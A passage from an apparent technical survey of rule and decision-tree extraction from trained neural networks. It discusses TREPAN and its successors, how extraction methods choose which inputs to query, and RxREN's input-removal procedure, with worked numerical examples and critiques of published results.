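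Craven chose these problems because the networks predicted better than ordinary trees on them, so the accuracy results don't show how well TREPAN would do on an arbitrary tabular dataset.

Craven also switched off parts of TREPAN one at a time and measured fidelity as the trees grew. Without m-of-n tests, fidelity was lower on most problems for the same number of nodes. On the promoters problem, a single m-of-n test matched the network better than much larger trees with one feature per test. Craven points out that this comparison doesn't hold the total number of conditions fixed, and one test with twelve conditions may be no easier to read than a tree with twelve tests.

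Switching off the extra queries gave mixed results. In this version TREPAN still learned from the network's labels for the training examples, but invented no new inputs:

- On heart disease, promoters and NETtalk, fidelity was clearly worse. On the first two it often fell as the tree grew, a sign that the later splits were fitting chance patterns in a few examples.
- On protein coding and voting there was little difference. Craven puts the protein result down to the size of the training sets, which held about 15,000 sequences each.
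- On the telephone problem, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%.

The extra queries more than doubled the rate at which the tree disagreed with the networks. Craven concludes that the invented inputs were misleading, because the telephone features depend strongly on each other and TREPAN draws each feature's value separately.

### The exchange-rate network

TREPAN's lowest fidelity in the thesis came from a network that Weigend and colleagues had trained to forecast the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark, without rule extraction in mind. The network had 69 inputs, but training had removed the connections to all but 20 of them. It predicted the size of the change as well as its direction. Craven used TREPAN to build a tree that predicted only whether the network's forecast was up or down, and tested the tree on 216 trading days.

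The tree agreed with the network on about 80% of those days. Its first test brought fidelity close to that level, and further tests added almost nothing. The network's accuracy was 61.6% and the tree's was 60.6%, a difference of about two days. C4.5 reached 52.8%, the same as predicting that the rate would move as it had the day before. With so few test days, none of the differences between methods was significant at the 5% level.

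*Understanding Time-Series Networks*, the journal article on this experiment, fairly describes the tree as equal to its network in accuracy. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the tree reproduces the network's forecasts. The two disagreed on roughly 43 days, and each was right on about half of those days.

Craven defends the tree by pointing out that a trader who followed its forecasts would have had nearly the same gains and losses over the period as one who followed the network. Most of the network's outputs lay close to zero, where a tiny change turns "up" into "down". Craven argues that the tree missed many of these small reversals but captured the large predicted moves. The tree had 5 tests with 14 conditions, while the trees learned directly from the data had 53 to 103 tests.

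A network that decided whether a lift should stop or continue gave a similar result. A tree with four tests agreed with it in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Nearly all the disagreements came where the network rated the two actions about equally. Fidelity counts every disagreement the same, so it can understate a tree's practical value when the network's outputs are numerical. Craven suggests adding a third class, such as "either", for the close cases.

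### Later versions of TREPAN

Craven's program also included a "single-test" version of TREPAN, which uses one feature per test. In *X-TREPAN*, Karim and Zhou (2015) compared this version with their extension, which handles numerical targets and networks whose connections skip layers. They concluded from three data sets, on body fat, outages and university admissions, that X-TREPAN was significantly better than both single-test TREPAN and C4.5.

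The evidence for this is weak. In Karim and Zhou's tables, X-TREPAN gets 1,155 of 1,602 admissions cases right and single-test TREPAN gets 1,153. On body fat, the difference is three people out of about 63. On outages, the text gives X-TREPAN's accuracy as 92%, but the table gives 85%. Karim and Zhou also don't report fidelity, so their results don't show how well either method's trees describe the networks.

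*Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks* (Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec, 1999) describes FUZZYTREPAN, a method that grows fuzzy decision trees. In these trees, a condition such as "blood pressure is high" can hold to a degree, so a patient near the threshold partly follows both branches. The method also uses extra rules of thumb to generate artificial inputs. Because it changes both the tree and the way inputs are generated, comparing its fidelity with TREPAN's wouldn't by itself show which change was responsible for any difference.

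### How much do the extra queries add?

The most useful retest is Dancey's *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (2008), because it measures the fidelity of C4.5's trees, a baseline that Craven and Shavlik left out. Dancey's ExTree generates inputs the way TREPAN does but grows and prunes an ordinary tree in the style of C4.5. (*A Survey of Neural Trees* describes the result as a CART tree, but in Dancey's thesis the splits and pruning follow C4.5.) Dancey measured the fidelity of both ExTree's and C4.5's trees in ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation on 12 small data sets.

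The thesis also separates the two things that ExTree takes from the network, which are new labels for the training data and labels for invented inputs. These are the fidelity figures, in percent, for six of the data sets and the average over all 12:

| Data set | C4.5 on true labels | C4.5-style tree on network's labels | ExTree, invented inputs equal to training data | ExTree, four times as many |
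|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 97.1 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Diabetes | 83.9 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| Balance scale | 77.5 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Sonar | 73.4 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Grub damage | 53.1 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 80.6 |
| Primary tumour | 55.9 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 80.5 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 88.6 |

A high fidelity score doesn't always show that a tree learned from its network. In the iris row, a tree that learned nothing from the network also reaches 97% fidelity, because the problem is easy and the tree and the network are both nearly always right. Dancey therefore calls the iris result the worst of the set.

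On average, relabelling the training data raised fidelity by almost 6 points, and doubling the data with invented inputs added a little over 1 more. On the balance-scale data, which come from an exact formula without noise, relabelling did not help, but fidelity kept rising as Dancey added inputs. On sonar, extra inputs slightly lowered fidelity. Dancey suspects that dependencies between features cause such drops, and Craven suspected something similar for the telephone data.

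*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) also found small gains for a later method that chooses its queries actively. On a breast-cancer data set its trees had a fidelity of 0.956, against 0.949 for CART, and on 97 prostate-cancer patients the figures were 0.842 and 0.820. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct.)

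TREPAN's queries can still be useful despite these results. In Craven's thesis, TREPAN used up to 10,000 queries at every node, and they clearly helped on heart disease and promoters. Dancey's largest runs used only four invented inputs per training example, or about 200 for the smallest data set, which has 57 examples. But the results do mean that a good part of the fidelity on small tables comes from relabelling, which needs no invented inputs. This also matters for reading later comparisons. The "TREPAN" baseline in *NN2Rules* is a tree trained only on relabelled data, so its scores don't measure the method that Craven and Shavlik described.

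Scores also vary widely. ExTree agreed with the network on only 71% of the primary-tumour cases, which have 21 possible classes, and on 79% of the grub-damage cases, which have four. TREPAN's scores above 90% come mostly from two-class problems, where there are fewer ways to disagree.

### Trees with formulas in their leaves

Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, raised fidelity further with ExLMT, a method that puts a logistic regression in each leaf. The regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each class, so the boundary inside a leaf can be slanted, as with a hyperplane rule.

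With twice the original data, as in ExTree's main test, average fidelity over the 12 data sets was 93.3%, compared with 87.6% for ExTree. Fidelity rose from 92.3% to 98.4% on heart disease, from 92.4% to 98.3% on diabetes, and from 80.8% to 93.9% on balance scale. The overall improvement over ExTree was statistically significant.

ExLMT did worse on two data sets, zoo and iris, and Dancey and colleagues suggest that simple logistic regressions suited these easy problems better than a tree. But the fidelity figures reported for them, 93.7% and 95.8%, are identical to the trees' accuracy on the same data, so they may be copying errors. The C4.5 column in the same comparison is also mislabelled. It repeats the figures for trees trained on the network's labels, which makes ExLMT's lead over C4.5 look smaller than it was.

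The trees are much smaller as well, at least by the number of nodes. ExTree's trees for diabetes had 55 nodes on average, and ExLMT's had 4. But one of the leaves in an ExLMT tree for diabetes contains this formula:

15.49 − 0.13 × pregnancies − 0.08 × plasma glucose + 0.04 × blood pressure − 0.02 × skin thickness − 0.13 × body mass − 2.49 × family history

Dancey and colleagues think this leaf is at least as easy to understand as the 23-node branch that C4.5 grew in its place. They didn't ask any readers, and they concede that whether ExLMT's trees are easier to read overall is a matter of opinion.

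## Which inputs should the network be asked about?

A method that learns from a network's outputs can submit the training inputs, which are realistic, but there may be only a few hundred of them. It can also generate many more inputs, though these may be unlike any the network will receive in use.

The simplest choice is to ask the network only about the training inputs. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) describes pedagogical extraction as fitting a readable model to these inputs, relabelled with the network's predictions. Relabelling produced most of the gain in fidelity in Dancey's experiments, but it leaves a tree with too few examples at its deeper nodes.

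### Two thermometers on one machine

A small example shows what can go wrong. Two thermometers measure the temperature of the same machine, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 degrees. The first is exact, and the second is off by up to 5 degrees in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. A network raises an alarm when the two readings add up to more than 100.

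For real readings, one test is almost enough to match the network. The rule "alarm if the first reading is above 50" differs from the network only when the temperature is so close to 50 that the second thermometer's error moves the sum across 100. An error of e degrees does this over a range of e/2 degrees, and the average size of e is 2.5, so the rule disagrees with the network on 1.25% of real pairs and has a fidelity of 98.75%.

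Now suppose that an extraction method draws each reading separately, as TREPAN does. Each reading is spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, so the generated pairs cover all combinations of possible readings. The two readings are within 5 degrees of each other in fewer than 10% of these pairs, and the remaining pairs could occur only if a thermometer broke.

On the invented pairs, the one-test rule has a fidelity of just 75%, so the method keeps splitting. If it uses information gain and tests one reading at a time, the next two tests are:

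- If the first reading is 50 or less, is the second above about 60?
- If the first reading is more than 50, is the second above about 40?

These tests raise fidelity on the invented pairs to 83% but make the tree three times as large. Fidelity on real pairs stays at 98.75%, because a working machine never gives a first reading below 50 and a second above 60, or the reverse pattern on the other side.

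The same happens as the tree grows further. The network's decision boundary is a diagonal of the square, and real pairs reach only the middle 5% of it. A tree needs 39 tests to approximate the diagonal with a staircase of 20 equal steps. This tree's fidelity on invented pairs is 98.75%, the same as a single test achieves on real pairs.

Craven suspected this kind of problem in the telephone data. But the extra tests can still be useful for some purposes. If a thermometer breaks, readings of 30 and 80 become possible, and an engineer may want to know whether the alarm will go off. The choice of queries determines where the tree will match the network, so the right choice depends on which inputs matter to the person reading the tree.

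### Covering the whole input space

The most thorough option is to ask about every possible input. *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks* (Taha and Ghosh, 1999) introduced BIO-RE (Binarized Input-Output Rule Extraction), which does this for networks whose inputs are all true or false. BIO-RE submits every combination of inputs to the network and records the outputs in a truth table. As Zilke notes, any rule learner can then turn the table into rules, and the choice of learner determines how far the rules trade exactness for simplicity.

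A table listing the network's output for every combination of n binary inputs has 2ⁿ rows. For 60 inputs, filling it in at a million queries per second would take more than 36,000 years. In *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features*, Mereani and Howe (2019) calculate the network's exact function only when the feature space is small.

When a full table is small enough to compute, it eliminates sampling error, and rules that reproduce it have perfect fidelity. However, the table gives impossible cases the same weight as possible ones. A network usually receives a feature such as blood group as four true-or-false inputs, one for each group. These inputs have 16 combinations, but only 4 can describe a real patient. With five such features, only about one row in 1,000 is possible, so a rule learner given the whole table would mostly be fitting impossible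 cases.

A table can't list every value of a continuous input. *A statistics based approach for extracting priority rules from trained neural networks* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2000) introduced STARE, which instead samples each continuous input densely across its range. According to Zilke, the implementation used 100 values per input. Five continuous inputs would then give ten billion combinations, so STARE first looks for rules that use only discrete inputs. It adds a continuous input only when it can find no more such rules, and it chooses the one whose values cluster best.

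A grid of 100 values for each of the two thermometers takes only 10,000 queries. But about 90% of those queries again test impossible pairs, because an even grid, like TREPAN's separate draws, doesn't reflect how the readings depend on each other.

### Staying close to the training data

ANN-DT (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) takes its new inputs from near the training inputs. It measures the distance from each candidate to the nearest training input and compares this with a reference value, so that the enlarged data set still resembles the original. The network labels the new inputs, and a variant of CART grows the decision tree.

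This largely solves the thermometer problem. If every new pair has to lie within 5 degrees of a real one, its two readings can differ by at most about 12 degrees. The reference distance is a compromise, because a very short one yields near-copies of the training inputs and a long one allows impossible pairs again.

ANN-DT also accepts networks with numerical outputs. Schmitz and colleagues tested choosing splits by how strongly each input affects the network's output, and found that this sometimes worked much better than the standard criterion. They report that ANN-DT compared favourably with CART in three case studies. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, reviewed the same results and counted a gain in accuracy on only one of the three data sets.

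Some methods avoid impossible inputs by writing no rules for them. *Hypercube-Based Methods for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of extractors that divide the input space into boxes and write one rule for each box. Such a method can keep only the boxes that contain training inputs, and add random inputs labelled by the oracle to decide what each rule should predict. If we cut the thermometer square into 100 boxes of 10 by 10 degrees, real pairs can fall into only 28 of them, so the other 72 need no rules. The rules then give no prediction for an input in one of the missing boxes.

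### Searching for informative inputs

A realistic input can still reveal nothing new about the network. If the first thermometer shows 10 degrees and the second 12, the alarm stays off, and testing ten thousand similar pairs would add no information. Several methods therefore search for more informative inputs.

Two of these methods use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, drops the worst and makes new candidates by mixing and slightly altering the rest. *KDRuleEx* (Sethi, Mishra and Mishra, 2012) uses one much as TREPAN uses its sampler. As Zilke explains, it generates new examples when too few remain for the next split, and it presents the result as a decision table. *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks* (Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya, 1999) runs the genetic search first, querying the network to find prototypes. It then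 selects a subset of the prototypes and uses a standard learner such as ID3 or C5.0 to grow a tree from them.

The score determines which inputs such a search finds. A search for the pair of readings with the strongest alarm would end at 100 and 100, which doesn't show where alarms begin. A search for points on the decision boundary would find many, but 95% of the boundary consists of readings that no working machine ever produces.

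A later method called ALPA gets around this by starting from real inputs. In the version that Arzamasov and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. Take the training inputs for which the model's prediction is least certain.
2. For each one, find the nearest training input that the model puts in the other class.
3. Sort these pairs by distance, closest first.
4. Create new inputs on the line between the two members of each pair.

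In the thermometer example, a typical pair might be (49, 48) and (52, 53). The new inputs lie between them, close to the part of the boundary that matters. The first step requires numerical scores from the oracle. Arzamasov and colleagues think the generator of Krishnan and colleagues does almost the opposite of ALPA's, but they didn't test it because they found its description too unclear.

### Real inputs without true labels

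True labels are often the hardest part of a data set to obtain. A hospital may have thousands of patient records but know the eventual diagnosis for only a few hundred. In rule extraction the network supplies the labels, so the other records can also serve as queries, and the relationships between their features are real.

Johansson, Löfström and colleagues (2006) took this idea to its limit in *Rule Extraction from Opaque Models* by extracting rules from "oracle data", the test inputs paired with the opaque model's predictions for them. On 17 public data sets, rules extracted only from oracle data were significantly more accurate than rules the same algorithm extracted from training data. They also beat standard decision trees and were significantly more compact.

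The comparison favours oracle data by design. It tests the oracle-data rules on the same inputs they were extracted from, though the extraction didn't use the true answers, and it tests the competing rules on inputs not used to extract them. The result therefore doesn't show how well the oracle-data rules would match the model on future inputs.

How the extracted rules treat other inputs matters less when the inputs to classify are known in advance. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2012) apply the approach to this situation, which they consider very common, in *Obtaining accurate and comprehensible classifiers using oracle coaching*. For example, a bank choosing which of its 10,000 current customers should receive an offer already has all their records. It can extract a small tree that fits the network on those customers, and it doesn't matter how the tree would treat anyone else.

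### Sampling from a mixture of Gaussians

Where extra real inputs aren't available, a better model of the data can help. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, by Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani, keeps TREPAN's plan of drawing fresh inputs at every node but replaces its sampler. The new sampler is a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clouds:

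p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ ∏ᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ)

Here φⱼ is the share of the data in cloud j, and N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ) is a bell curve for feature i with centre μⱼᵢ and width σⱼᵢ. To fit these numbers to the training inputs, the standard EM algorithm repeatedly works out how likely each input is to belong to each cloud, then moves and resizes the clouds accordingly.

Within each cloud the features are independent, as they are in TREPAN's sampler, so the correlations come from the positions of the clouds. Suppose ten clouds lie along the thermometers' diagonal, each covering ten degrees. The difference between the two readings in an invented pair then has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. That is still too large, since the figure for real pairs is 2.9, but it is far closer than the figure of about 41 for readings drawn separately.

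#### Drawing inputs inside a node

Each test in these trees compares one feature with a threshold, so the path to a node confines each feature i to an interval from sᵢ to tᵢ. The method first works out how much of each cloud falls inside all these intervals:

φⱼ × ∏ᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After rescaling these weights to add up to 1, the method picks a cloud at random according to its weight and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve inside the interval.

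For example, suppose two equally large clouds are centred on readings of (30, 30) and (70, 70), with a standard deviation of 10 in each direction, and a node requires the first reading to be above 60. Only 0.13% of the first cloud meets this condition, against 84% of the second, so the method picks the second cloud 99.8% of the time. The second reading then nearly always comes from the curve around 70, even though the node doesn't test it. A sampler that treated the readings separately would still take the second reading from the curve around 30 half the time.

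These draws follow the mixture exactly, unlike TREPAN's draws for m-of-n tests. They also avoid a weakness of "born-again" trees, an earlier method by Breiman and Shang. That method generates inputs freely and discards those that don't reach the node, so few new inputs remain deep in the tree.

The network labels n inputs at each leaf, and the method uses them to find the best split. It measures how mixed a region C is by the Gini impurity, weighted by the share of inputs that fall there:

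H(C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) × Pr[C]

The gain of a split is H for the leaf minus H for its two parts. At each step the method splits the leaf with the highest gain, whereas TREPAN chooses which node to split based on the disagreement left at each node.

#### What the convergence theorem guarantees

With infinitely many queries at each node, this procedure would compute every gain exactly and grow a tree T*. The paper proves that the tree grown from n samples per split approaches T* as n grows. For any ε, δ > 0, there is an n for which the two trees agree, with probability at least 1 − δ, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs drawn from the fitted distribution.

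For simplicity, the proof treats every tree as complete down to a fixed depth. The first of its two main assumptions is that the input density is continuous, bounded, and zero outside some finite range. A Gaussian density is never zero, but cutting off its far tails changes little.

The second assumption is that no two splits, and no two labels for a leaf, tie for best. This assumption fails for the thermometer network if the readings are independent and evenly spread. "First reading above 50" and "second reading above 50" then have exactly the same gain, so chance decides between them however large the sample is. The two one-test trees agree on only half of the invented pairs. Exact ties are rare in practice, and a slight change to the network's weights would break this one.

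The theorem concerns how close the extracted tree is to T*, which can itself be a poor match for the network. With the tie broken, a one-test tree for the thermometers would still disagree with the network on about a quarter of the invented pairs, no matter how many queries it used. The theorem also gives no formula for n, and the agreement it describes is on the fitted distribution rather than on real inputs. The bound in Ozaki and colleagues' TREPAC is more useful to an auditor because it limits disagreement with the network itself.

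#### How the trees compared with other methods

The method had higher fidelity than CART on all 12 combinations of data and model that the paper tested. The gains on two medical networks were small, as the previous section noted. Some others were larger. For the squared errors in this table, lower is better:

| Data | Model | Measure | Extracted tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | Neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
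| Dermatology | Random forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Car fuel economy | Neural network | Squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Neural network | Squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Mountain car | Control policy | Agreement | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Pendulum | Control policy | Squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |

The paper also compared its trees with born-again trees at imitating two models. The first was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features of 578 patients. The second was a policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart. The new method had higher fidelity than both CART and born-again trees at every tree size, which the paper attributes to less overfitting in the larger trees. The diabetes forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24, but this doesn't affect how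 well a tree can imitate it.

Trees with 31 nodes also matched the models much better than rule lists, which are ordered chains of if-then-else rules. The program for rule lists required continuous features to be cut into bins, which turned the four inputs of the cart problem into 28. According to the paper, this may have made the rule lists overfit. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from sampling, rule form or binning.

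The paper also reports a test of whether people could use the results, in which 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about the diabetes forest from a tree and from a rule list. They did better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger. On a question that required them to identify which lines of the model applied to patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list.

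Some of the questions were hypothetical, such as whether quitting smoking would lower a patient's predicted risk. Checking the answers against the forest meant considering patients with one feature changed. Such a patient may have a combination of features that is rare in the records, so a sampler that imitates the records too closely can leave out the inputs that a what-if question is about. The tree's answers still matched the forest's on all four diabetes questions that could be checked, while the rule list's matched on three.

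### A comparison of sampling schemes

Most papers on new extraction methods compare them only with trees trained on the original data. Of the 21 earlier methods that Arzamasov and colleagues reviewed, only three were introduced with an explicit comparison to another pedagogical method. Their study fills some of this gap by varying only the source of the invented inputs.

They used 30 data sets with two classes and continuous features. They took 100 or 400 training examples from each, in 25 splits, and trained a random forest or boosted trees (a sequence of trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it). A generator then produced new inputs, the black box labelled them, and a standard algorithm learned a readable model from the original and generated examples. For decision trees, most generators brought the total to 100,000 examples. A tree with eight leaves would then have 12,500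 examples per leaf on average, so a shortage of data can't explain the differences between these generators.

When the trees could grow freely, almost every generator made them more accurate. But with 400 training examples, when the trees were limited to eight leaves or their size was tuned, several generators tended to make them less accurate than trees trained on the original data alone. These included the three that draw each feature separately, from a uniform distribution, a single normal distribution, or a kernel density estimate as TREPAN does. The thermometer example suggests this is because a large tree has room to test for impossible inputs, while in a small tree each of those tests takes the place of a useful one.

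Four generators raised both accuracy and fidelity in the small trees, and all four start from a real training input and stay near it. One draws from a kernel density estimate of all the features together, which amounts to picking a training input and slightly shifting all its values. Another draws evenly from a ball around each training input, much as ANN-DT does. The other two, SMOTE and MUNGE, move a training input by an amount that depends on its distance to neighbouring training inputs.

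The benefit held on average, but not in every run. With a random forest, 400 training examples and trees of tuned size, joint kernel density beat the original data in 479 of 750 runs, tied in 64 and lost in 207.

Arzamasov and colleagues also tested the generators on subgroup discovery, where the aim is to find a single rule that picks out many cases of one class. The score multiplies the share of cases that the rule covers by how far the class's frequency among them exceeds its overall frequency. For example, a rule that covers 30% of cases and raises the frequency from 50% to 80% scores 9%. These are the average scores, in percent, for one search algorithm with boosted trees as the black box:

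| Source of the added inputs | 100 training examples | 400 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (original data only) | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Training inputs, relabelled | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Even spread over each range (like STARE) | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Kernel density, each feature separately (like TREPAN) | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Kernel density, all features together | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Balls around training inputs (like ANN-DT) | 8.0 | 9.1 |
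| Mixture of Gaussians (like Bastani's method) | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Near the decision boundary (like ALPA) | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Real inputs without true labels | 8.2 | 9.3 |

The two kernel density rows are the most informative comparison because they differ mainly in whether the sampler preserves the relationships between features. Modelling the features together gives a better rule than adding no generated samples, while modelling them separately gives a worse one.

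The mixture of Gaussians did worse than separate sampling here, although in theory it should do better. (With decision trees it was neither a clear success nor a failure.) A mixture fitted to a few hundred points may describe them poorly. The study also drew all its inputs at once, whereas *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* and TREPAN draw new ones at each node, so it tests their models of the data but not their full methods. Its black boxes were all sets of trees, and networks may behave differently far from their training data.

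Real inputs without true labels did best in the table. With decision trees, they also tended to give more accurate results than joint kernel density sampling, even though they never outnumbered the sampled inputs. So if the inputs a network has received in use were logged, they are worth trying before artificial ones.

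## How does RxREN find rules by removing inputs?

M. Gethsiyal Augasta and T. Kathirvalavakumar published RxREN, short for "rule extraction by reverse engineering the neural network", in 2012. It gives the network the training inputs with one feature blanked out and records which answers change, whereas the sampling methods covered so far try to give the network realistic inputs. If the network starts to misclassify some patients when it no longer receives their blood pressure, then blood pressure must have mattered for those patients, so RxREN uses their readings to write a condition for the class they belong to.

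### The procedure

Jacinto, Moschettoni and colleagues, in *Variante enfocada en fidelidad de un algoritmo de extracción de reglas*, describe the method in detail before modifying it. RxREN starts with the examples that the network classifies correctly, and then works as follows:

1. Set input i to zero in every example and run the examples through the network. Call the set of examples that the network now gets wrong Eᵢ, and their number errᵢ. Do this for each input in turn.
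2. Remove the input with the smallest errᵢ, or all of them together if several tie. If accuracy falls by 1% or less, leave them out and go on to the next smallest count. Otherwise put them back and stop removing inputs.
3. For each remaining input i and each class k, count the examples in Eᵢ that belong to class k, and call this number qᵢₖ. If qᵢₖ > α × errᵢ, input i gets a range for class k, which runs from the lowest to the highest value of the input among those qᵢₖ examples. The user picks α between 0.1 and 0.5.
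4. Join the ranges for each class with "and" to make one rule per class. Put the rule with the most conditions first, and turn the last rule into "otherwise".
5. Delete each condition whose removal doesn't lower the accuracy of the rules. If a condition has to stay, try deleting only its lower limit, then only its upper limit.
6. Try new limits taken from the examples that the rules still get wrong, and keep those that raise accuracy.

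Jacinto and colleagues describe the first step as zeroing all of an input's outgoing weights, whereas Zilke describes it as zeroing the input itself. The effect is the same because units receive the input only after it is multiplied by a weight, so RxREN doesn't need access to the weights. Augasta (2013) adds in *Novel algorithms for Knowledge discovery from neural networks in Classification problems* that the network needs no retraining after the removals, and that the search for rules is short because it covers only the misclassified examples.

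RxREN discards the examples the network misclassifies before it starts, so they don't affect the ranges. This suits someone who wants accurate rules, but not an auditor, so Jacinto and colleagues changed the method. Their version keeps all the examples, relabels them with the network's answers as TREPAN does, and uses fidelity instead of accuracy in every later step. It also lets fidelity fall by up to 5% when it removes inputs. In their list of steps, the reference value resets after each successful removal, so several removals could each lower fidelity by that much.

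### A worked example with three inputs

Suppose a network decides whether to water a garden plot from three readings between 0 and 10, for dry soil, heat and wind. It waters the plot when

2 × dryness + heat + 0.1 × wind > 13

RxREN works from 12 plots, without access to this formula. The network classifies all 12 correctly, so the accuracy of any rules on these plots equals their fidelity.

| Plot | Dryness | Heat | Wind | Score | Network's answer | Wrong without |
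|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 20.3 | water | dryness |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 19.6 | water | dryness |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 17.2 | water | dryness, heat |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 17.4 | water | dryness, heat |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 16.5 | water | dryness, heat |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 12.1 | don't | – |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 11.7 | don't | – |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11.4 | don't | – |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 10.2 | don't | – |
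| 10 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 10.5 | don't | – |
| 11 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 11.3 | don't | – |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6.8 | don't | – |

The error counts are 5 for dryness, 3 for heat and 0 for wind. RxREN removes wind, which does not lower accuracy. It then tries removing heat as well, but accuracy drops to 9 out of 12, so it keeps heat and stops removing inputs.

All the collected examples belong to the "water" class, so only that class gets ranges. Dryness runs from 4 to 9 among plots 1 to 5, and heat runs from 5 to 8 among plots 3 to 5. The first version of the rules is therefore "if dryness is between 4 and 9 and heat is between 5 and 8, water; otherwise don't". It gets 10 plots right and wrongly leaves plots 1 and 2 unwatered.

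Those two plots are the driest. The network's output for them is still "water" when the heat input is removed, so RxREN didn't use them to calculate the heat range, which made the range too narrow.

Next, RxREN tries to prune the conditions. Deleting either condition, or just its lower limit, lowers the score to 9. Deleting the upper limits doesn't change the score, so RxREN removes them, which leaves "dryness at least 4 and heat at least 5".

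In the last step, RxREN sets the lower limit on heat to 2, the lowest heat among the plots the rule still gets wrong, plots 1 and 2. This corrects both plots but makes the rule wrong on plot 8, so the score rises to 11. Raising the limit to the next value, 3, lowers the score. The final rule is "if dryness is at least 4 and heat is at least 2, water; otherwise don't", with a fidelity of 11/12 on these plots.

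### What zero means

Every error in this example is a failure to water, because zero is the lowest possible reading and low readings make the network less likely to water. If the heat sensor instead reported coolness (10 minus heat), and the network's weights were adjusted to give the same answer for every plot, setting coolness to zero would mean maximum heat. The network would then wrongly water plots 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12, all in the "don't" class.

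So the range for heat moves from "water" to "don't water", where it runs from 0 to 6, and "water" keeps only its range for dryness. No choice of limits for these two conditions gets more than 9 of the 12 plots right, whichever rule comes first. The change of scale has made the rules worse, even though the network still computes the same function of the weather.

Setting an input to zero can also give the network a case unlike any it has received. An adult's blood pressure, for example, is never zero. If blood group is coded as four true-or-false inputs, setting the group A input to zero leaves a group A patient with no blood group. The network's output for such a case may be poor evidence of how it uses the input for real patients.

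Rescaling each input so that its average is zero would make the choice of units irrelevant. The changed inputs might still form impossible combinations with the others, as can happen when TREPAN draws features separately.

### Two inputs that carry the same information

Removing one input at a time can also miss an input that matters. Suppose a network reads two thermometers that always agree, and raises an alarm if either one shows more than 50 degrees. Removing one thermometer changes no answers, because the other still triggers the alarm. Each thermometer therefore has an error count of zero, even though the alarm depends only on temperature.

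The rule about ties stops RxREN from discarding both inputs. When it tries removing the two together, the network never raises an alarm and accuracy falls sharply, so both inputs stay. But neither has any collected examples, so the condition qᵢₖ > α × errᵢ becomes 0 > 0, which is false. As a result, neither input gets a range, and the final rules can't mention temperature.

If the thermometers differ slightly, dropping the first might change no answers while dropping the second changes three. RxREN then correctly removes the first and keeps the second. However, in both Zilke's outline and the steps given by Jacinto and colleagues, RxREN collects the misclassified examples only once, before removing any inputs. The range for the second thermometer therefore comes from just those three examples, even though every alarm now depends on it. The last two steps may correct this by widening the range.

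### Exclusive-or

The difficulty is greater when the effect of one input depends on another. The standard example is exclusive-or on two bits, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Take a network that gets all four cases right, and drop each bit by setting it to zero:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Answer without x₁ | Answer without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
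| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |

Removing either bit causes two errors, so the bits tie. Removing both leaves a network that always outputs 0 and is right half the time, so RxREN keeps both.

For x₁, the collected examples are (1, 0), which belongs to class 1, and (1, 1), which belongs to class 0. In both of them x₁ is 1, as it has to be, since setting a bit to zero can change the answer only if the bit wasn't zero already. Both classes therefore get the range "x₁ = 1". The same reasoning gives both classes "x₂ = 1". After the range step, RxREN has two identical rules:

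- If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, then class 0.
- If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, then class 1.

This holds for any α below 0.5. At α = 0.5 there are no ranges, because each class has one of the two errors and 1 is not greater than 0.5 × 2.

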